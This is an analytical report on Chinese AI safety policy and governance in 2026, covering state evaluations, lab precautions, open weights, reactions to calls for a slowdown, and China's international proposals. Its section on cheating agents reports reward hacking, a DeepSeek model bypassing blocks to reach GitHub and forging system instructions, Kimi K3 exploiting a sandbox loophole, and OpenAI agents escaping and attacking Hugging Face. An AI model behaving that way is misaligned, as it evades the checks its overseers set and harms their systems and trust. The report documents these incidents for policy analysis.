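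CAICT didn't name the two models it rated high-risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its results. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also removes much of the pressure to improve, because customers can't avoid a high-risk model if they don't know which one it is.

Other tests were closer to the state's usual concerns. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content risk.

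CAICT published only narrow results in 2025. In February 2026, it added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, three months after ranking loss of control a medium-low priority. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the rest or publish the results. The first results of 2026 were about agents on personal devices, and many of these agents did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

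### What companies did in 2026

Z.ai took the clearest precaution. On 14 August it announced that it would delay publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in a controlled environment and worked on the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a harder test of writing working attacks.

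This problem resulted from the company's own choice. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, and the model was much less impressive on general knowledge. Z.ai argues that the same skill helps people repair software. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered free scans to the volunteers who maintain open-source programs.

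Two weeks may be enough to warn the maintainers of a few important programs, but probably not for most users to install the fixes. Z.ai also admitted that it could not control how people used the weights once they were public. The safeguards seem to have had some effect on the released version. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user who otherwise loved GLM-5.3 complained that it refused more requests than its predecessor. That is only one person's experience, and someone with enough skill can retrain an open model to refuse less.

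Concordia AI reported that by late October Moonshot had also restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. ByteDance set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside its model laboratory and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work as mainly finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. The department grew out of an existing data team, and its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. It may improve safety, since what a model learns depends on its data, but its existence doesn't show that ByteDance is preparing for a loss of control.

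Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel it too. Thorbecke (2026) quotes the remark in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, adds that Xu also acknowledged a need for balance, and argues that speeding up is the wrong answer in both China and the United States.

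A joint American and British evaluation cited by Lawfare supports Xu's point about the gap. It put Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models. But if the gap is six months, Chinese developers will soon face the same risks even if they don't hurry, and they could use the time to learn from American mistakes. GLM-5.3 had already nearly closed the gap in hacking. Huawei also signed the 2024 commitments, which say that AI brings "unpredictable risks" and do not make precautions conditional on a company having experienced the danger itself.

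### Agents that cheat

Chinese developers' papers suggest that they have begun to face problems with how AI agents behave. Thorbecke reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The underlying problem is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent might look up the answer online instead of solving the problem.

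Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews the technical papers Chinese laboratories published in 2026. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used whatever network access they had to search for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model found another route to the code-sharing site GitHub after its developers had blocked the usual ones. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of the company's internal systems. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". In August, testers at an American start-up also saw Kimi K3 exploit a loophole in its sandbox.

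Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking follows from training a model hard towards an imperfect goal and is "not a bug that can be patched". If they are right, the problem will get worse as agents become more capable. Their conclusion, which was about their own products, is a more specific reason for concern about loss of control than most official documents contain.

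None of the papers reports that an agent broke out of a properly secured sandbox or attacked another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and no outside tester has found such a case. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities since 2025, but not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, but in OpenAI's case the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to go public.

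Z.ai's experience shows how little control a company may have over what it discloses. It posted a list of the flaws found by GLM-5.3 on its website, saying that all were already known. It later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

### Open weights and export controls

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Openness has so far suited both the companies and Beijing, because it wins foreign users, spreads Chinese technical standards, and gives Beijing something to offer developing countries. In July 2026, one day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi urged the Shanghai conference to encourage open source. But he also warned about the speed of AI in the same speech, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary.

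Openness can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its investigators first turned to leading closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. They instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that they could run as they liked.

Attackers can also use open models freely. In August the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. The developer of a closed model can at least cut off an abusive customer. In its 2025 tests, Concordia AI found open and closed models about equally safe overall, though open ones had notably lower safety scores on biological risks. The tests may understate the difference because they assessed models as released, not with their safeguards removed.

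Some Chinese scholars want a compromise on open models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University think these models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a sudden jump in capability could change this. They propose a national centre to assess open models and sort them into three tiers by how capable they are and how far they could spread. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government may also adopt a tiered system. Such a system might restrict a model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3 but let a translation model stay open.

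Export controls are another way to limit the spread of models. In summer 2026 the commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tightening controls on AI, possibly including limits on sending weights and training data abroad, according to the Trivium China Podcast. New controls had followed by late October. Concordia AI judged that they are "not the end of open weight", so they change less for ordinary releases than some people expected from the talks.

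The controls also probably have little to do with long-term risk. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, written while the controls were still under discussion, found it unclear whether officials feared unsafe AI or the leaking of Chinese know-how. To prevent catastrophe, officials would restrict models according to what they can do, and would worry about a Chinese criminal as much as a foreign one. To protect trade secrets, they would restrict whatever foreign competitors want most, however harmless, and leave Chinese users alone. A rule that applies only at the border better fits the aim of protecting trade secrets, though it could also keep a dangerous model away from some foreign attackers.

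The United States may move in the same direction, since in August the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. Lawfare expects both governments to be unhappy once anyone can download a powerful hacking tool.

### What safety has cost the companies

The signatories of the 2024 commitments accepted all six clauses at once, so the text doesn't show which ones they would keep if doing so hurt their business, but their conduct gives some indication. Z.ai gave up two weeks and annoyed some users, and Moonshot restricted what customers could do with its model. Both were responding to the danger of hacking, which they could measure and which already had victims. Companies' interests and the state's also largely coincide on hacking, because Chinese networks run on the same flawed software as everyone else's.

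Chinese companies and laboratories have published candid papers and some good research on loss of control, but no Chinese company is publicly known to have delayed a model because of it. The big developers have not said publicly what result would make them stop. Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals. On 30 September Zeng Yi told Party cadres, in a newspaper of the Central Party School, that nobody should develop superintelligence until people can be sure of controlling it. Z.ai can agree with him without giving anything up until it has a model that might count as superintelligence.

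## Conviction or positioning: competing readings of the record

Few Chinese promises about long-term risk have so far required anyone to give up much, so people who have read the same documents disagree about why China makes these promises. Some see real and growing concern. Others think safety language serves other aims, such as a place in rule-making, access to American chips or the protection of Party rule. Still others think China's leaders have hardly had to consider long-term risk, because they don't expect AGI soon.

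### Real concern that comes second to growth

According to China Media Project, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Sheehan and Singer hold a more careful version of this view. MIRI collects Chinese statements to show that an international agreement is possible.

The best evidence for conviction is the change in official language. TC260's warnings have become more specific every year, and senior politicians now use some of the same words. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. He had previously said that AI should stay under human control, which stated an aim without naming the danger. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that sudden gains in capability,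 the automation of AI research and incidents that served as "warning shots" had all pushed AI up Beijing's list of priorities.

Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories and government offices that still put catching up with the United States ahead of concern about AI's dangers. When Anthropic released Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Some engineers regard an AI catastrophe as a problem for whoever is ahead. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI, told the reporters that people in American laboratories may simply see more dangerous things.

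This reading is hard to disprove. If a government can be worried and still put growth first every time, almost nothing it does would count against its sincerity.

### Safety as a means to something else

China has several reasons besides safety to use safety language. One is to be included in rule-making, which was probably the government's main reason for backing CnAISDA. Another is to argue against American export controls. In the July speech, after his line on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint interpreted as a criticism of the American ban on selling China the best chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China fears others will use "security" as a tool to restrict its technology.

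Writing for China Media Project, Colville focuses on the protection of Party rule. Colville read the standard and its test questions, and also gave three chatbots a harmless request in English for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model suggested some, with similar praise. Z.ai regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

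Colville claims that Chinese officials put political obedience first, but not that they are lying about safety. Colville adds that some Western researchers count an authoritarian government's use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself. A model could therefore pass China's safety tests and still contribute to one of the dangers that foreigners want safety rules to prevent.

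This reading explains the content rules well, but not why TC260 would describe a machine that copies itself and seeks power, since censorship doesn't require that scenario. The wish for influence abroad doesn't fully explain it either, because TC260 wrote mainly for domestic readers. Raising a danger to gain influence also doesn't make the danger false, and China may want both the influence and protection from the danger.

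### A question that seems far off

Tse told AFP that Beijing sees AI as something closer to electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation, and "not a 'god-in-a-box'". Sheehan gave Thompson a similar account in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). He thinks China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but value it as an aid to manufacturing, science and other industries. They judge new AI results without asking whether AGI is close, which Americans ask every time.

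Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets officials, is more dismissive. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's quest for immortality and prefers China's practical approach. He wants China to win over developing countries by offering cheap, open models, at a loss if necessary. But he expects AI to disrupt civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and fears that it will divide people into those who control AI and those controlled by it.

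If the leaders think like this, they could rank long-term risk low without being callous or cunning. They would have little reason to give anything up yet, and they might change their minds quickly if the technology changed.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

The answer matters because many people think America can't slow down unless China does, and expect that China won't, a view Thompson often hears. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that only American companies are racing to build AGI.

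ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents the dispute as a conversation between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points to a decade of state support for AI and to the meetings and investments that followed DeepSeek's success. The Skeptic replies that there is no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and that the state hasn't pooled the country's resources to build it. Much of the excitement about DeepSeek went into ordinary products, including air conditioners. The Skeptic has the better case on government policy. Spending also supports the Skeptic's view. Brookings puts the AI spending announced by four American companies for 2026 at $650 billion, and describes Chinese developers as mostly competing on other things.

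The evidence about companies has since shifted towards the Believer's view. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investors' meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was plainly determined to build AGI. In July, Tang Jie told Z.ai's staff that the company would spend two years working on self-improving AI, in an effort called the "Touch High Project". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe.

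They may still imagine something less extreme than Americans do. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in machines as capable as people but not in machines far more capable. Qian, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop through robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion in software. China has a large robotics industry but few advanced chips, and America has the opposite, so each side's forecast favours what it already has. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* judges that China is not close to automating AI research, which could turn out to be decisive.

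The Chinese state doesn't appear to be racing to build AGI, but several Chinese companies are trying to build it and the state isn't stopping them. Chorzempa describes these companies as fast followers that expect to borrow the safety methods American laboratories develop. That only helps if those laboratories solve the safety problems and publish the solutions.

### The reaction to the call for a slowdown

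American companies had been discussing restraint since the summer. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a pause that would apply only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on one another. An analysis from Fudan University noted that both the United States and China would have to join. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

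On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democracies then try to reach terms with authoritarian governments. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Amodei also wanted to keep the chip controls, and warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger".

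Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It objected most to the order of Amodei's proposed steps. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarises the editorial as saying that he wanted to choke China's progress and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown. The editorial listed his methods as banning sales of chips and chipmaking machines, pursuing Chinese companies that train models on American models' answers, and guarding American model weights against theft.

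On 14 September China Daily called the executives' statements a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the three aims the newspaper alleged: to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. The foreign ministry's spokesman made his remark about "fearmongering" the same day. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a reporter had asked him about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead threatened American security, so he may have been dismissing fear of China rather than fear of AI.

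The rejection of Amodei's plan is weak evidence of indifference to the risk, because a worried government would probably also have rejected a plan that asked China to accept limits after its rival had secured a lead. The details of the replies are more useful, since neither Global Times nor China Daily argued that the danger was imaginary. Global Times warned that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control", and wrote days later that legitimate safety concerns needed global discussion. China Daily ended by supporting the planned safety talks with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

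In June, an opinion piece in Huanqiu (2026), the Chinese-language site of Global Times, granted that discussing safety had real value but argued that the real risk at present was a few companies using fear to control the technology, not machines escaping control. It compared a "brake" on AI to a quota that freezes latecomers in place after the leaders have taken the early gains.

Distrust of the messengers better explains September, and Beijing had grounds for it. Anthropic had published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. President Trump rejected any slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts told Qi (2026) that both the American supporters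 of a slowdown and their opponents wanted to contain China.

Americans were suspicious as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the leading company to set the pace. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who does not speak for Beijing, compares Anthropic's beliefs about competition with China to religious dogma.

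### Cheap statements and costly acts

Global Times argued that a company that truly wanted to slow down would act that way, and pointed to Anthropic's planned share sale and huge purchases of computing power. Checking whether conduct matches stated aims is a reasonable test for governments as well as companies.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere, meaning it would give something up to reduce the risk, or strategic, meaning it talks about safety only for other gains.

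| What the observer sees | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Probability of sincerity afterwards (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader calls for human control of AI | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| The government holds back a leading model for months after a loss-of-control test | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| The government does not hold back any model for this reason | 70% | 95% | 42% |

To update, the observer divides the first chance by the second and multiplies the starting odds by the result. For the speech, 95 divided by 85 is about 1.1, so even odds become 1.1 to 1. The change is small because a strategic government would very likely make the speech too. For the delay, 30 divided by 5 is 6, so even odds become 6 to 1.

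Ten speeches are only slightly better evidence of conviction than one, because a government that gives one speech for tactical reasons would be willing to give the other nine for the same reasons. If each speech were independent evidence, the ten together would raise the probability of conviction to about 75%.

The last row shows that the absence of a sacrifice is weak evidence of insincerity. It lowers the probability of sincerity only to 42%, because even a sincere government would usually not have made one yet, especially if its leaders think AGI is decades away.

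An act must also cost a strategic government more than it is worth. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months, which was expensive, but a government interested only in censorship would have wanted the same delay. These acts would be more informative:

- holding back a leading model, or stopping its training, because people might lose control of it;
- letting independent or foreign inspectors into a laboratory and allowing them to publish what they find;
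- passing a law that sets a level of capability at which developers must stop;
- telling other governments about a serious incident that nobody outside China had noticed;
- restricting the most dangerous open-weight models at home as well as abroad.

If China accepted inspectors in exchange for American chips, this would not clearly show conviction about AI risk, because a government seeking only strategic advantage might take the same deal. An offer to accept inspectors without such a reward would be much better evidence.

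China hasn't publicly done any of these things over loss of control; Z.ai's delay was about hacking. Tang has promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how models reach their decisions, but this is still a promise, and he made it while announcing the work on self-improvement. CNA points out that Beijing also hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

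### American conduct under the same test

The July statement by laboratory employees committed them to little, since it asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen. Anthropic has since done more. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and METR published its finding that AI help was making the models improve nearly twice as fast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

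Critics doubt that the delay cost Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the products currently earning money came out on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though an index was also adding the company that day. Tech Trenches still believes the delay was real, because Anthropic had disclosed it in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day rule to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

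The use of outside evaluators is probably the best evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be reluctant to let outsiders see its work and publish awkward results. The six-week delay is weaker evidence, since a company about to sell shares might accept it for the sake of its reputation. Even so, no Chinese developer is publicly known to have made a comparable sacrifice over self-improving AI, perhaps partly because Chinese developers are behind and disclose less.

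The Chinese and US governments look more alike. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that a White House accord favours embedded evaluators, but supporting a safeguard does not in itself mean giving anything up. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

People in Washington also invoke safety and fear of China for other purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One researcher there described an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some of these people surely believe what they say, just as some Chinese officials who object to chip controls may fear losing control of AI.

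American promises to slow down after securing a bigger lead also lack a clear threshold. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls several people in Washington saying that tighter export controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

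## China's proposals at the United Nations and other world bodies

Chinese leaders' views on long-term AI risk shape global rules only if other governments adopt them or have to work around them. Since 2023 Beijing has put those views into speeches, a UN resolution and, in July 2026, a treaty.

### How a state shapes rules abroad

A government can put a subject on the agenda, most easily when it hosts the meeting. It can write the first draft, which leaves other delegations amending its wording. Where an organisation decides by consensus, any member can also block a decision. The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow the process can be. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, since 2017 mainly in a formal group of experts. The main question is still whether to regulate them further.

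Governments often copy technical standards into laws and purchasing rules. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's new standards group on AI safety, wants to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Other countries could then accept a Chinese laboratory's test results for an AI model.

A state can also build a coalition that agrees on a position before larger meetings, or supply the technology. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also gets that model's safeguards and its answers to political questions, without signing any agreement.

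The best evidence of influence would be a phrase that China proposed and other countries adopted in a text despite having reason to resist it. A clause that negotiators dropped because China objected would be equally good evidence, but delegations rarely publish such details. The number of signatures is weaker evidence, because a country may sign to get the training or investment on offer.

Judged by wording alone, the United States has also influenced China. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, lists promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI among the purposes of the treaty that China sponsored two years later.

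### Six texts compared

The table covers the main texts that China has proposed or signed, along with one by experts whom a Chinese-led body convened.

| Text | On control and catastrophe | On development, sovereignty and access | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should always remain "under human control" | "Equal rights to develop and use AI"; no "exclusive groups" | A Chinese statement of principles |
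| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help for developing countries to build capacity | 28 countries and the EU; not binding |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity building, July 2024 | General references to risk | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | Adopted by consensus; not binding |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Emergency response and shared testing | "Respect for national sovereignty" | Issued by a conference |
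| World Internet Conference framework, November 2025 | Joint action against AI "running out of human control" | Sharing of technology with poorer countries | Expert advice |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | "Collectively address AI risks" | "Bridge the AI divide" | A treaty; 38 founding members |

States' commitments on catastrophic risk are weakest in the texts that commit them to the most on access to technology. The main exception is the expert framework, which no government has to follow.

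### From the Security Council to the summits

China called for international governance of AI at the UN before it had a formal proposal. The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023, at the meeting where Zeng Yi warned of extinction, that the world must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He also wanted the UN to coordinate the principles for governing AI.

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative that October. Its line on human control is addressed to developers, in a passage about testing AI and making it more predictable. Most of the rest concerns relations between states. Under the Initiative, countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they sell AI products abroad, avoid using AI to interfere in others' internal affairs, and support UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. The Initiative doesn't describe how people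 might lose control of AI, or what such an institution could do about it.

Two weeks later, at Bletchley, the vice science minister Wu Zhaohui repeated the line about equal rights to develop and use AI. The declaration China signed there was blunter about danger than China's own Initiative, mentioning catastrophic harm and problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent. But Britain hosted the summit and led the drafting, so China's signature shows that it was willing to accept the text but is not evidence that it influenced it.

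At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They cited a model's ability to evade human oversight and to replicate without permission. China did not join the agreement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the separate commitments for developers. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about catastrophe, while the United States and Britain declined to sign.

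Of these three summit texts, China did not join the one that came closest to setting limits on dangerous abilities. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and China may have had political reasons, since relations with the hosts and their allies also matter at such events.

### The resolution that Washington supported

China had its clearest success at the UN in July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop and use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, whose own resolution China had supported in March.

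Diplomats can read the phrase "non-discriminatory business environment" as an objection to export controls on chips, which the United States had no intention of lifting. The phrase stayed in the text anyway, and nearly the same words appear in the 2026 treaty, whose members are to establish an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI.

This example meets the test for influence better than any other in the record, but it is still fairly modest because the resolution is not binding and American controls continued. It also concerns trade, and no comparable Chinese phrase about loss of control has yet moved from a Chinese draft into a text that Western governments adopted.

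### The 2025 Action Plan and the UN's new bodies

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, China presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals for cooperation. The safety proposals are more practical than anything in the 2023 Initiative. As Concordia AI summarises them, countries would assess risks, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies, build shared testing platforms and recognise one another's test results. They would also spend more on making AI systems understandable and write safety guidelines for open-source communities.

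Several of these measures would help against long-term risk. For example, a regulator that learns within hours that a model has escaped in another country can warn its own power companies. But the plan doesn't set a level of danger at which anyone would have to stop, and it came out under the conference's name, with no ministry in charge of implementing it. Concordia AI therefore considered its practical effect uncertain.

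At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges. Safety was on the agenda, but the official summary gave it little emphasis.

The plan also called for the early launch of two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members had already agreed, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, to create both. The General Assembly set their terms of reference the month after the plan came out, which makes China look more influential than it was.

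Two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese, though they serve in a personal capacity. Song Haitao heads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has worked on standards for robots. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a provincial research laboratory. Neither is among the Chinese scientists best known for warning about extinction, but Wang signed a 2024 declaration urging cooperation on safety risks. Concordia AI expects both to be most interested in applications, capacity building and institutions.

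The panel's job is to assess evidence each year, and its first report was due at the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva in July 2026. The United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence". Magliveras is sceptical for a different reason, arguing that the UN's current initiatives can't produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

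### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has tried to fill that gap with its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when officials had only three broad goals and a tentative plan to base it in Shanghai. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no country had formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026.

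The first 29 signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The Russian outlet 360.ru lists all 29, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

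China had built part of this coalition in advance. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates a declaration on AI cooperation by the leaders of a regional bloc that includes China and Russia. The declaration's opening lists nine countries, all of which have since signed the agreement on the new organisation. India also belongs to the bloc, but it is not on the list and was not among the agreement's 29 original signatories.

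The United States and the EU stayed out of the organisation. A commentary published by Ludovika, a Hungarian university, attributes this to American hostility to regulating AI and to the EU's own AI law, which takes a different approach. China is the only founding member known to have companies near the AI frontier. A ban by the organisation on a dangerous kind of training would apply to DeepSeek but not to OpenAI, so China has little reason to propose one there.

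### Powers and legal status

Magliveras describes an organisation in which a Council of all members makes the decisions and a Secretariat supports it. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can provide it, train officials, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. It is also meant to promote "convergence" with the UN's work. His list does not include inspecting laboratories, testing models or halting their development.

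The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, so 18 votes, fewer than half the membership, could carry a decision. China therefore has no formal veto, and smaller countries could in theory outvote it.

Money may give members more influence than votes do. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, adjusted for what they can afford. The organisation can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. A member that contributes far more than the others could still have a great deal of informal influence.

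The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the text of its decision, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that Vesti reported on 18 November. With only China and Russia, the agreement would still need one more ratification. The Russian accounting website Klerk.ru lists 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

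Magliveras worries that the organisation could start too early. If it opened with three members, two would make a quorum and could take decisions in the name of a world body. For comparison, he reports that by August 2026 nobody had ratified the treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024.

Members seem more interested in access to AI than in loss of control. After China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry promised to focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes what it calls the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. Iran asked for affordable computing power and models, and for a department of AI ethics. It also urged action against military AI, which the agreement excludes from the organisation's work.

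### The experts' framework for frontier risk

The strongest proposals on catastrophe are in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the expert programme behind it. More than 40 organisations contributed, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and experts from Germany, Russia and Brazil also took part.

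The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself, so the foreign experts probably influenced the text less than the list of names suggests. The framework is advisory and doesn't commit the Chinese government, despite the CAC's role in the conference. It appeared on a research repository in November 2026, but its title page is dated a year earlier, so it wasn't a response to the OpenAI agents' escape or to the American calls for a slowdown.

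Besides warning about human survival, the authors point out that the world has no quick way to halt dangerous research. They propose:

- an international agreement to prevent loss of control, with requirements for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile uses of AI;
- a system open to all countries for monitoring the most capable models and testing them jointly;
- international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms;
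- an emergency mechanism that could suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology, or stop a deployment.

The last proposal goes well beyond the official Action Plan. It would amount to an international power to stop a laboratory, which even most Western governments have not endorsed. The chapter doesn't specify who would declare an emergency or what would happen if the country concerned refused to comply. Refusal is the hardest problem for any such scheme, since the country with the most dangerous model may also be one of the most powerful.

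The paper draws lessons from existing organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, combines inspections with technical help, which appeals to countries that want something in return for being monitored. The paper accepts that AI governance can't simply copy such bodies. A model's weights are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because someone can copy them onto a drive.

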